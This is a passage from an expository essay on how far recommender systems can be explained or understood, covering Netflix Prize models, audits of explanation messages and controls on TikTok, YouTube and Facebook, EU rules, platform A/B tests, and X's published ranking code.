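A latent-factor model can still give some reasons for its recommendations. In 2008 Yifan Hu, Koren and Volinsky published a way to divide a recommendation into contributions from the items a person has already watched. They designed their model for viewing records instead of star ratings. For each person and item, it uses a preference p, which is 1 if the person watched the item and 0 if not, and a confidence c, which is higher when the evidence is stronger. For example, watching a programme several times is stronger evidence of liking it than watching it once.

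Suppose that the model has one factor and has already learned a value y for each item. It then chooses the viewer's factor x to make this total as small as possible:

Σ c(p − xy)² + λx²

Here λ is the strength of the regularisation. The solution is

x = Σcyp / (Σcy² + λ)

and the score for a new item is x times that item's factor. Unwatched items have p = 0, so they drop out of the top of the fraction. It is left with one term for each item the person watched, and those terms are the contributions.

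In this example, a viewer has watched two films, with factors 1 and 0.5 and confidences 5 and 3. The model is scoring a third film, which has a factor of 0.8 and a confidence of 1 because the viewer hasn't seen it. With λ = 1, the calculation is as follows.

1. The bottom of the fraction is 5 × 1² + 3 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.8² + 1 = 7.39.
2. The top is 5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 6.5, so the viewer's factor is 6.5/7.39, or about 0.88.
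3. The score for the third film is 0.8 × 0.88, or about 0.70.
4. The first film supplies 5 of the 6.5, which is 77 per cent of the score. The second supplies the other 1.5, or 23 per cent.

A display could show that the program recommends the third film mainly because of the first. The two contributions add up exactly to the score. With many factors, the same split works if matrices replace the division.

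But the score would fall by only about half if the viewer had never watched the first film, so the 77 per cent is easy to misread. With that film's preference set to 0 and its confidence set to 1, as for any unwatched item, and the item factors unchanged, the denominator falls to 3.39 and the score becomes 0.8 × 1.5/3.39, or about 0.35. The score falls by less than 77 per cent because the second film now counts for more. Removing the second film instead lowers the score by about 17 per cent. The split accurately describes how the program calculated the score, but it is a poor guide to how the score would change if the viewer's history were different.

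The display also doesn't explain why the factors are 1, 0.5 and 0.8. The first film counts for so much partly because the viewer's confidence is high and partly because its factor is large. The model learned that factor, together with all the others, from the viewing records of everybody else in the dataset. "Because you watched the first film" is the result of a long calculation, and the display leaves out the part that made the two films similar.

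### What blending does to the reasons

A blend of models can still give this kind of explanation if it is a weighted sum and each model in it can divide its score among past films. Each film's contribution to the blend is then the sum of its contributions to the models, with the same weights. But Töscher and colleagues note that the best weights need not be positive. With a negative weight, the arithmetic can be correct but give a reason for watching something that nobody would accept. Suppose one model has a weight of 1.5 and credits a past film with 0.5, while another has a weight of −0.5 and credits it with 0.6. The film's contribution to the blend is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. The second model gives the film more credit than the first does, but its negative weight turns that credit into a deduction.

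Many of the winning ensemble's inputs came from neural networks and decision trees that had already combined other predictors, so it wasn't a simple weighted sum either. In such blends, the effect of one predictor can depend on what the others predict, so there is no single correct way to divide credit among them.

Reading the component models one at a time would not help much, because Töscher and colleagues trained many of them to improve the blend, even when that made them less accurate on their own. After each round of training, the program measured the error of the new model blended with all the earlier ones, and it stopped training when that error was lowest. As the ensemble grew, models often trained well past the point where they were most accurate alone. Koren also deliberately overfitted some of his models to improve the blend.

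Some components predicted the mistakes of other components instead of ratings. In one chain, a small neural network first predicted ratings with an error of 0.9136. A second model used similar films to predict the network's mistakes, which reduced the error to 0.8904. A third corrected the second for changes in the customer's average rating over time, which reduced the error to 0.8878. Someone who inspected the third model would find corrections to the second model's corrections, and would learn little about the film from them.

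Greg Linden, who blogged about recommenders, felt "a little queasy" about the much smaller 2007 blend. In *bellkor ensemble for recommendations* (2007), he wrote that this type of ensemble was difficult to explain and that it was hard to understand why it worked. He also expected it to overfit. Later results didn't support that worry, at least for ratings from the same dataset, since the 2009 winner did almost as well on the secret ratings as on the public ones.

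### What Netflix used

Netflix adopted some of this work. In May 2009, before the final ensemble existed, Bell and colleagues, who included Jim Bennett of Netflix, wrote that the company had built the team's discoveries into an improved version of its algorithm and was testing it. Netflix engineers wrote in 2012 that the company had put into use two methods from the first year of the contest, a latent-factor model and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network. They wrote that the company had not adopted the final ensemble because its extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work.

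The teams would probably not have been surprised. Bell and colleagues had already said that using many methods helps win competitions, but that a few well-chosen ones make an excellent system. Piotte and Chabbert warned that not all of their ideas would be usable in a real recommender.

Netflix's stated reason for not deploying the full ensemble was the engineering effort required, so the decision does not show a company rejecting software it could not understand. The system it did deploy was simpler, but still not readable in the way a map is, because it included a restricted Boltzmann machine, whose hidden units have no assigned meaning either.

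### How the two guesses hold up

Karnofsky was right about the general method. The teams ran their models, looked at the results and refined the models, thousands of times, and they didn't need a proof that the ensemble would work. But there is little evidence for his guess that they did this by looking at why the algorithm recommended what it did. They mostly looked at the total error and at patterns in the ratings. Koren's report is detailed enough to give the learning rates of individual parameters, but it never mentions a tool for tracing one prediction to its causes.

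This doesn't prove that no such tool existed. The teams were documenting a prize-winning algorithm, and they may not have thought their own plots and scripts worth describing. Inspecting errors was easy. After the contest, Tom Slee downloaded the winning predictions, loaded them into a database and plotted the remaining error for all 17,770 films, as he describes in *Netflix Prize* (2009). He wanted to know about *Napoleon Dynamite*, a comedy rated by 116,362 people whose ratings were notoriously hard to predict. A plot like this shows a developer which films the ensemble predicts badly, but not why.

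Yudkowsky is more likely to be right about the winning ensemble itself. Its negative weights, nonlinear blends and chains of corrections make it very unlikely that anyone could have given a short, true reason for one of its predictions. But the example only weakly supports his wider claim that most AI algorithms are not humanly understandable, because Netflix paid only for accuracy. That gave the teams a strong incentive to add hundreds of predictors for a gain in the fourth decimal place.

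A team that wanted to explain its recommendations could have stopped much earlier, with a neighbourhood model, which predicts a rating from the viewer's ratings of similar films. Koren says these models are popular partly because their recommendations can be explained. His best one had an error of 0.8870, against 0.8762 for his best factor model, and both are far better than Cinematch. But his neighbourhood model also contains learned weights between pairs of films, which someone would have to explain.

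The most direct test would have been to show the builders a new customer's history, ask them to guess what the ensemble would predict, and check whether they beat the simple baseline of averages. Koren's report mentions no such test, and neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky proposed one.

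## Explanations and controls offered to users of recommenders

Unlike the Netflix Prize teams, who had their models' code and data, users of a recommender see only the items it picks, sometimes with a short message about why an item appeared. TikTok's messages include "You commented on similar videos" and "This video is popular in your country". Many services also have buttons for rejecting an item. These messages and buttons are the nearest thing most people have to the interfaces that Karnofsky described. Researchers can test the messages by comparing the stated reason with what the user did, and the buttons by pressing them and counting what the service recommends afterwards.

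### How a service picks a reason

A typical video recommender predicts how likely the user is to watch, like or comment on each candidate video, combines these predictions into a score, and shows the highest-scoring videos. This produces only a ranking, so developers have to add a separate step to generate any written explanation for the user.

One way to explain a recommendation is to split its score into contributions, as Hu, Koren and Volinsky did with past viewing, and show the largest. The reason shown is then at least part of the calculation. It is easier to write a list of stock sentences, attach a condition to each, and show one whose condition is true. For example, the condition for "You commented on similar videos" might be that the user has commented on a video with the same hashtag. That could be true even if the ranking model never uses hashtags.

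Developers can also run a simple recommender alongside the complex one. Suppose a neural network picks a thriller, and a simpler program that only compares films by their shared viewers would have picked it too, because many of its viewers also watched a film the user saw last week. The service then shows the user the simpler program's reason. But the network may have picked the thriller for a different reason, and might have picked it even if the user had never watched the other film.

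Stock sentences and borrowed reasons are examples of post hoc explanation, which developers compute after training for a model they did not build to be readable. Such an explanation can be correct about the user and the film but wrong about why the system recommended the film. A user who watched a similar film last week will find the explanation sensible, and will have no way to tell if the ranking actually depended on something else, such as the time of day.

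### What people want from an explanation

*Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012), by Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff, distinguishes seven aims that an explanation can have. Transparency means showing how the system works, and scrutability means letting users tell the system it is wrong. Effectiveness means helping people make good decisions, and efficiency means helping them decide quickly. An explanation may also aim to persuade people to try an item, increase their trust in the system, or make the system more satisfying to use.

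Tintarev and Masthoff warned that these aims can conflict. In their experiments with film and camera recommendations, they tailored explanations to the features each person cared about. People may have found the tailored explanations more satisfying, but the tailoring made them worse at judging whether they would like the item.

Only transparency directly requires an explanation to be faithful. Scrutability also requires it if users correct the system by disputing its reasons, because changing a reason that didn't affect the ranking won't change the ranking. The other aims don't require it. For example, a good plot summary helps someone decide whether to watch a film, even though it contains nothing about the recommender.

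Early experiments concentrated on persuasion. In 2000 Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl showed users of MovieLens, a film recommender, 21 different explanations and asked how likely each would make them to see the film. The most convincing was a simple bar chart of how people with similar tastes had rated the film. A statement of how often MovieLens had been right before came second, though it contained no information about the film. Users also responded well to being told that a film starred one of their favourite actors, even though MovieLens made its predictions from ratings, so the actor could not have been the reason for the recommendation.

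Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney asked in 2005 whether explanations help people judge an item. Users of a book recommender rated a book after seeing only the explanation, and again after reading about the book. The closer the two ratings, the better the explanation had informed them. The bar chart of similar users' ratings, which had been very convincing in 2000, led people to overestimate how much they would like a book. They judged more accurately when the explanation listed matching keywords or the books they had rated that most influenced the recommendation.

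This evidence is useful for designing displays, and a company that wants more clicks has a reason to choose the bar chart. But someone who judges a book correctly from its keywords may still be unable to predict what the system will recommend next.

### Checking stated reasons against known facts

A researcher can check whether a stated reason is true only by knowing something about the real one. In *Investigating ad transparency mechanisms in social media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) bought advertisements on Facebook, where advertisers choose an audience by listing attributes such as age range, location and interests. The researchers could then compare the attributes they had chosen with what Facebook displayed when someone who received the ad pressed "Why am I seeing this?".

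They found the explanations often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Apart from age, gender and location, a message included at most one of the attributes the advertiser had selected, and this tended to be the one that applied to the most people. For example, if an advertiser targets smartphone owners who are interested in bankruptcy advice, and 80 per cent of users own a smartphone but only 1 per cent are interested in bankruptcy, the message will include the smartphone and leave out the bankruptcy interest. That is true but hardly explains why this particular person saw the ad.

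An advertiser could also exploit the rule by adding a very common attribute to hide a sensitive one. According to Quartz, Facebook responded that it aims to catch malicious advertisers when it reviews their ads, before anyone sees them. This review may stop some abuse, but it doesn't make the message more informative when the advertiser is honest.

The messages also had a second part about other possible reasons, which, according to Quartz, could include a location even when the researchers hadn't specified one. Quartz also wrote that a company might keep its explanations vague because people found very exact reasons creepy. They said they wanted specific explanations, but they would rather read that they were loyal to a brand than see their purchases listed.

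Even a full list of the attributes the advertiser targeted would explain only part of why a person saw an ad. Many advertisers want to reach the same person, and Facebook's own system decides which of their ads to show. The researchers controlled the targeting but could not see how Facebook's system made that decision.

TikTok's tool tells users why its recommender chose a video. The technology blog Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them* quotes the announcement, in which TikTok said that it ranks videos using a combination of factors drawn from a user's activity. Pixel Envy called the tool a limited step forward and compared its narrow range of reasons with those given for ads.

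Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used automated accounts to test the reasons TikTok gives for recommending videos. Because they had programmed everything the accounts did, they could check each explanation against a complete history. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34 per cent of the videos it recommended to one account that had never commented on anything.

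One account is enough to show that the message can be false, since comments that don't exist can't have caused a recommendation. The reason for the error is harder to know. Perhaps the ranking model had predicted that the account would comment, and a stock sentence reported the prediction as something that had already happened. This is a guess, and Mousavi and colleagues noted that outsiders understand little about how platforms generate these explanations. A user who believed the message might decide to comment less, which this account couldn't have done because it had made no comments.

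The method can show that a reason is false, but it can't confirm that a reason is true. If an account has commented on cooking videos, the same message would match its history even if TikTok chose the video because the account had watched similar ones to the end. Other reasons are too general to be much use even when they are true. Mousavi and colleagues found that explanations always included some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, which doesn't explain why TikTok picked that video over the thousands of others that are popular there.

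### Whether the buttons work

A user can reject a video without knowing why it appeared, so controls can be effective even if explanations are false. In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested four of YouTube's controls. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* describes data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that recorded their recommendations. According to Deccan Herald, the researchers analysed more than 567 million recommendations.

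The main part was a randomised experiment in which the extension gave volunteers a button for rejecting a video. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, nothing. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. The effect of each kind of feedback is the percentage by which it reduced that rate compared with the control group.

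Compared with pressing nothing, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of these unwanted recommendations, removing the video from the watch history prevented 29 per cent, the dislike button 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent. Engadget reported that some people resorted to watching while logged out or through a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from.

YouTube objected that its controls deliberately don't remove whole topics or points of view, because that could create echo chambers. This defence is reasonable in some cases, since someone who rejects one political video may not want to lose all the others. But Mozilla counted videos that resembled the rejected one, and a person who presses "Not interested" presumably expects to see fewer of those. The disagreement comes partly from the button's label, which doesn't specify how much one press should remove, and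 without a decision on that, nobody can say exactly when the control has failed.

In the more recent *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) experimented on the main feed of TikTok's mobile app. Their method comes close to changing one cause while keeping everything else the same. They recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok as an account watched or skipped videos, altered them so that they appeared to come from a new account, and sent them again. TikTok then treated the new account as if it had the same viewing history. To check this, they copied one account four times and requested the next 200 videos for each copy without watching any. The amount of cooking content in the copies' feeds was statistically indistinguishable from that in the original's, and far higher than in new accounts' feeds.

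The experiment on the controls had three phases of 200 videos each.

1. An account searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through its main feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest. Cooking rose to 44.5 per cent of the feed, compared with 8.5 per cent for an account that skipped everything. Sports betting reached 44.5 per cent and fitness 38 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent each.
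2. The researchers copied the account. Some copies skipped all videos, while others watched the videos on the topic and then marked each one "Not interested".
3. Half of the copies continued as before. The others went back to watching videos on the topic.

In a preliminary test on cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for accounts that pressed "Not interested". The last figure was 84.4 per cent lower than the first, and not significantly different from the figure for an account with no history. This took few presses, since 4.75 per cent of 200 videos is between nine and ten.

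The full experiment had five runs for each of three topics. In 10 of the 15 runs, pressing the button reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping them did. In the other five, skipping worked about as well. The button therefore has some effect on TikTok, but users have to find it in the share menu or by holding a finger on the video.

TikTok's 84 per cent and YouTube's 11 per cent do not show how much better one button is than the other, because the studies used different methods. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally and chose which videos to reject, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' accounts had one interest and rejected it every time. Mozilla also measured similarity to a rejected video, while Kaplan and colleagues counted videos on a broad topic. Kaplan and colleagues did not claim that real users would see equally large effects. Their accounts never developed a new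 interest to replace the old one, for example, and the language model they used to decide which videos were on the topic missed about a fifth of the cooking ones when tested against human judges.

The third phase measured whether the correction lasted. Some accounts that had pressed "Not interested" throughout the second phase went back to watching the topic, and in 5 of the 15 runs they received significantly more of it than accounts that kept pressing. After skipping alone, this happened in 11 of 15 runs. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse, which is an apt word for someone trying to give up sports betting, because a few moments of weakness could undo a deliberate choice.

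But these accounts did start watching the videos again, and they watched every one that appeared. A recommender that ignored this would poorly serve a person who had changed their mind. Viewing alone doesn't show whether the user still wants the old instruction to apply. A control could settle this by prompting the user to say, or by letting people block a topic until they unblock it. TikTok has keyword filters that work somewhat like this, but the experiment didn't test them.

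All of these figures may also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only briefly. A company can change its ranking at any time, so users who have learned how a button behaves may have to relearn it.

### Interests written out in words

Pressing a button on one video is an awkward way to express a general preference, and Meta has tried more direct controls. In December 2025 it introduced "Your Algorithm" on Instagram, which lists a user's inferred interests and lets them add or remove topics. In February 2026 it introduced "Dear Algo" on Threads, which lets users change their feed for three days by writing a public post about what they want to see more or less of.

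Unlike Mozilla's four buttons, the list lets users specify roughly how much to remove, for instance by deleting "sports betting", without waiting for an example to appear. It also lets them notice a wrong guess about them before it has much effect.

However, a readable list of interests may not be what the ranking model uses. The model may work mainly with learned numbers, like the latent factors in the Netflix Prize, while a separate program turns the user's history into a few recognisable topics. The list may also be incomplete, as Andreou and colleagues found with Facebook's older Ad Preferences page, which listed attributes that the company had inferred about each user.

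The published experiments on YouTube and TikTok don't cover either of Meta's features, but the account-copying method would work well for testing them. A researcher could make two accounts with the same history, remove one topic from the first account's list, and compare the feeds. If removing the topic changed nothing, the list would not be a working control. If the topic disappeared, the researcher could resume watching videos about it and see how long the removal lasted. A "Dear Algo" request lasts at most three days by design, so it can adjust a feed temporarily, such as during a sports tournament, but is a poor way to correct a lasting mistake.

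### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users some explanation of their recommenders and some control over them. Under Article 27, a platform must set out its recommender's main parameters in its terms and conditions, in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. It must also describe any options users have for changing the parameters. If it offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the service that displays the ranking. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

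These duties require a general description of the system. A platform could comply by explaining that it gives more weight to watch time than to likes, and why, without explaining why it recommended any individual video. This could help users understand roughly how their behaviour affects their recommendations, but it wouldn't let them trace a bad recommendation to its cause.

*TikTok Search Recommendations* (2025) argues that TikTok has not given even a general description of how it chooses the search phrases it suggests alongside videos. TikTok's pages for creators attribute these suggestions to AI and a "variety of factors", but name only two, the comments on a video and what other people search for after watching it. The paper accepts that it is debatable whether Article 27 covers these suggestions. If it does, giving two examples seems well short of the required explanation of the most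 significant criteria and why they are important.

Enforcement has so far produced clearer results on users' choice of feed than on the accuracy of explanations. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram an easily accessible feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and to stop the apps from reverting to the profiled feed when users changed sections or reopened the app. Earlier that year, the European Commission made binding a set of commitments by the shopping site AliExpress, some of which concerned the transparency of its recommender. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for other breaches, namely misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted data.

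Anyone can choose the other feed, close the app and reopen it to check whether Meta obeyed the Amsterdam order. A regulator would need access to the ranking system, or experiments at least as careful as those on TikTok, to check whether the parameters a platform publishes are the ones that matter most.

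## What operators know about their own recommenders

A company that runs a recommender has access to its code, logs and trained models, and can change the ranking for some users to see how they respond. Karnofsky's approach depends on this kind of access. In practice, much of what the company's developers know comes from experiments on users, which measure the effect of a change but often don't show why it had that effect.

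### How an A/B test works

An A/B test compares two versions of a product on randomly chosen groups of users. For example, developers might test whether a new feed ranking makes people comment more.

1. The program assigns each account at random to group A, which keeps the old ranking, or group B, which gets the new one. If the groups are large, they will be nearly alike in age, habits and everything else.
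2. The developers choose a metric, in this case the percentage of users who comment on something in a day.
3. They compare the groups. With 100,000 users in each, suppose 20 per cent of group A comment and 20.5 per cent of group B. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is about √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 100,000), or 0.18 percentage points. The actual difference is nearly three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation.
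4. If nothing else they measure has got much worse, the developers release the new ranking to everyone. They may keep a small group on the old version, called a holdout, to see whether the effect lasts.

Developers can use this method to improve a model with millions of learned numbers without understanding how it ranks posts. But when comments rise, the total doesn't show whether people saw more posts from friends or more posts that annoyed them. Developers can add a metric for angry comments, but only if they already suspect the second explanation.

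Social networks add another problem because users in the two groups affect each other. If people in group B comment more, their friends in group A receive more replies and may behave differently too, even though group A's ranking hasn't changed.

### Political amplification on Twitter

Twitter kept a holdout for years. When it introduced a personalised home timeline in 2016, it left a random 1 per cent of users worldwide on the old one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed with the newest first. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group to study whether personalisation favoured some politicians over others. Several of them worked for Twitter. They compared the holdout with a sample of 4 per cent of the other users, and counted how many people in each group saw at least one tweet from a given politician or party.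 Their measure was

amplification = (share of the personalised group reached ÷ share of the holdout reached) − 1

An amplification of 0 per cent means equal reach, and 200 per cent means three times the reach.

The data covered 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries from April to August 2020. In six of the countries, personalisation amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals. In Britain it was 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones in the same country, contrary to a common belief.

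When Huszár and colleagues looked at politicians one at a time, however, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each person once, however many of its politicians that person sees. Suppose two parties have two politicians each. In the holdout, each politician reaches 10 people, with no overlap. In a personalised group of the same size, each reaches 20, so every politician's individual amplification is 100 per cent. If the first party's politicians both reach the same 20 people in the personalised group, the party reaches 20 people in each group and its amplification is 0 per cent. If the second party's politicians reach different people, its reach doubles from 20 to 40 and its amplification is 100 per cent.

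This is a clue to the cause, but it doesn't identify it. Huszár and colleagues suggested that parties might use Twitter in different ways, and left the mechanism to further research. They might have found it with more work, but they had no explanation even with a control group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts and colleagues who ran the system.

The percentages probably understate the real effect, because people in the holdout still saw posts that personalised users had shared. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve the ranking, so the system kept changing in response to the experiment.

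### Facebook's 2018 feed change

In late 2017 Facebook users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before, according to internal documents seen by Metz of CNN Business. In response, the company drew up a plan that December to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", and it launched the new ranking in early 2018. The formula gave points for each type of interaction, such as a like, a comment or a reply to an event invitation, and took into account how the people involved knew each other. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a way to favour friends and family over businesses and media.

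The company's own researchers later described the results as "an angrier place" in memos reported by the Wall Street Journal and quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review. They found that publishers and political parties had shifted their posts towards outrage and sensationalism, which drew comments and reactions and so ranked higher. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* summarises a 2019 internal report in which unnamed parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India complained that the change had forced them to be more negative.

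An A/B test before the launch would probably have missed this. A publisher writes one post for its whole audience, so it has little reason to write differently if only a few per cent of that audience has the new ranking. The incentive appears once everyone has the new ranking, and by then there are no unaffected publishers to compare with. Developers could have predicted the problem by thinking about what the formula rewarded, or tested for it by launching in one country first.

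Some of the evidence comes from people with an interest in the outcome. Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 that divisive material was doing well while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. The Wall Street Journal (2021) pointed out that his business depended on going viral on Facebook. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reported that Facebook defended the change and attributed partisan divisions to history. That is a fair answer to the charge that the feed created political hostility, but it doesn't address the researchers' more specific finding that publishers and parties had changed what they posted because of the ranking.

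### Finding a fault in the ranking

In October 2021 Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The feed was spreading posts that outside fact-checkers had marked as dubious, which it was supposed to show less often, and their views rose by as much as 30 per cent worldwide. Heath (2022), in *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media*, reported from an internal document that the engineers could not at first find the root cause. According to Business Insider, they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022, about five months after noticing the surge. Futurism adds that the fault had existed since 2019 but had no noticeable effects until October 2021.

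The internal document called this a "massive ranking failure" that exposed up to half of all News Feed views to "integrity risks". This figure measures exposure to risk, so it doesn't mean that half of what people saw was false. A spokesperson for Meta, Facebook's parent company, said that it had traced the cause to a software bug. The spokesperson also said that there had been no meaningful long-term effect on the company's metrics, which is reassuring only to the extent that those metrics are good.

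The Facebook episode described in Carpenter (2022), *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, supports a milder conclusion than the title. Facebook was monitoring views of misinformation closely enough to catch the surge, and its engineers eventually found a cause and removed it, as Karnofsky would expect. But this took months, during which the system did roughly the opposite of what they intended. Meta blamed an ordinary software bug, so the difficulty of interpreting a learned model may have had little to do with the delay.

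Court testimony from the same month as the repair suggests how hard it was to trace anything through Facebook's systems. Two veteran engineers appeared at a hearing in a lawsuit over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had misused Facebook users' data. Daniel Garrie, a court-appointed expert, wanted to know what information Facebook stored about people and where (eDiscovery Today, 2022). The hearing covered 55 of the company's subsystems. One of the engineers, Zarashaw, said he would be surprised if any single person could answer conclusively, Vice reported. Garrie also asked how to find out which systems held data that machine learning had inferred about users, and Zarashaw said he didn't know.

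Facebook did have a display for this purpose, a downloadable file of each user's information. Garrie thought it must be incomplete. According to The Intercept (2022), Zarashaw answered that finding the gaps would take even more work than creating the file had. An interface can therefore show useful information even when its developers have no easy way to learn what is missing.

The testimony was about where data was stored, not why a post ranks highly. But a recommender learns from stored data, and engineers who can't say where a kind of data goes will struggle to rule it out as the cause of a bad recommendation. Schneier on Security's *Facebook Has No Idea What Data It Has* (2022) also quotes Zarashaw as saying that the company produced few documents as it built things, that "effectively the code is its own design document often", and that he had found this terrifying when he joined.

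### What outsiders learned from Twitter's code

Publishing code should tell outsiders a lot if the code is the design document, but Twitter released only part of the code for its "For You" timeline in 2023. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, saw no sign that the code was fake, but called it highly redacted and incomplete. Twitter also left out the top-level files for building the whole system, so nobody could simply download and run it.

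The most useful part was the scoring formula, which the Knight First Amendment Institute described as the first that a major social media platform had published. The formula gives a fixed weight to the predicted probability of each response, such as a like or a reply, and adds up the results:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

Twitter's timeline ranking gave a reply that drew a response from the original author 75 times the weight of a retweet. Weights like this show outsiders what Twitter was trying to maximise, which they could not have worked out with any precision from years of using the timeline.

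Twitter's code reveals less about its effects. It raised the scores of tweets by paying subscribers, and many people wanted to know how much this would increase the tweets' reach. The Knight First Amendment Institute explained that the answer depended on the user and the tweet, because a higher score leads to more views, which lead to more responses, which affect later scores. The increase might be less than twofold or more than fourfold. Only Twitter could know, and only if it had run an A/B test.

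Amnesty International (2025) assessed the published code and concluded that X (formerly Twitter) had played a central role in spreading the false stories behind racist riots in Britain in 2024. The formula rewards predicted replies, angry or not, which makes the accusation plausible. But we can't tell from the code how far the stories would have spread under another ranking. The code may also have been out of date, since Social Media Today wrote that X had never updated the 2023 release, despite promising to do so.

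### The move to a learned transformer

X published a new version on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land reported. The ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, and X adapted it from the Grok model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In its documentation, X (2026) claims to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is a number that a programmer chose to calculate and give to the model, such as how often the user has liked this author's posts. Phoenix instead receives the sequence of things the user has liked, replied to or shared, and learns which parts of it matter.

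X's scoring formula has the same form in both versions, but the versions differ in how much of the process that produces each predicted probability was designed by a person. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), described the change as a move from counting real likes and shares to predicting them. That can't be quite right, because the 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities.

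The claim also applies to less of the system than it seems to. X still lists handwritten rules that remove old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts containing muted words. Other rules lower the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. People also choose the weights in the formula. Social Media Today quotes Musk describing the ranking as "purely AI", which is therefore wrong about the recommender as a whole, though it may fairly describe how Phoenix predicts what a user will respond to.

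Parts of the new design are easy to inspect. Phoenix predicts 15 named actions, from liking a post to reporting it, and engineers can check each prediction against what people do. If the model gives a thousand posts a 10 per cent chance of a like, about a hundred should get one. Phoenix also scores each post independently of the other candidates, so an engineer can remove one item from a user's history, score the same post again and attribute any change in the score to that item.

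The model itself is much harder to understand. Programs of this kind represent each account and post as a list of learned numbers, as the Netflix Prize models did with viewers and films. Phoenix finds these numbers with hash functions, which convert an identifier into positions in a table of fixed size. Two unrelated accounts can share a position, so a number in the table may not describe any single account. Sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a network's internal activity into recognisable parts, might help with later stages of the calculation. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that even X's own engineers were becoming less able to understand the system's decisions. He is an outsider and didn't test this claim, but it fits the design.

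### What was still missing

The January release was in one way less informative to outsiders than the 2023 code, because X withheld the weights in the scoring formula, citing security. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, readers could see that a block counted against a post and a reply in its favour, but not by how much. X also left out the trained model and any information about its training data. Users still posted long guides to going viral, which Thickstun said they could not possibly have worked out from what X had published.

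The same gap limits more serious claims. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argued that biases once visible in the source code were now built into the model, which had learned that posts provoking strong reactions get attention. This may well be true, but confirming it would require either the trained model or an experiment on real feeds.

X has since filled some of the gaps. In May it added a small trained version of Phoenix with two transformer layers, which anyone can run. Researchers can use it to learn how the design works, but can't assume that the live model has learned the same things. On 13 August X released 10 to 15 times as much code as before, along with the weights. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X held back the systems that use Grok to predict whether a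 post breaks its rules, so that spammers could not learn to evade them.

Even with the weights, some people misread the formula and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that this is wrong because the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts. A like has a weight of 0.5, so the 468-to-1 ratio implies a weight of −234 for a report. If Phoenix predicts a 10 per cent chance that a user will like a post and a 1-in-10,000 chance that they will report it, the predicted like adds 0.05 to the score and the predicted report subtracts about 0.023. A report that someone has already made affects scores only by changing later predictions.

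According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), X said that outside researchers had trained and run Phoenix themselves before the release. This is a good test of whether the code works, but it doesn't establish that the live system runs the same code, or that a copy trained on other data would rank posts in the same way. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk had promised in July to publish X's entire codebase after a security review, and to invite third parties to check that the running system matched it. That check would be more useful to outsiders than another release of code.

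### Experiments from outside

Researchers can learn what a ranking does without seeing its code. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets Twitter's ranking chose with a newest-first timeline and asked users what they thought of the tweets. They registered their plan in advance, so they could not pick their questions to suit the results. The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected.

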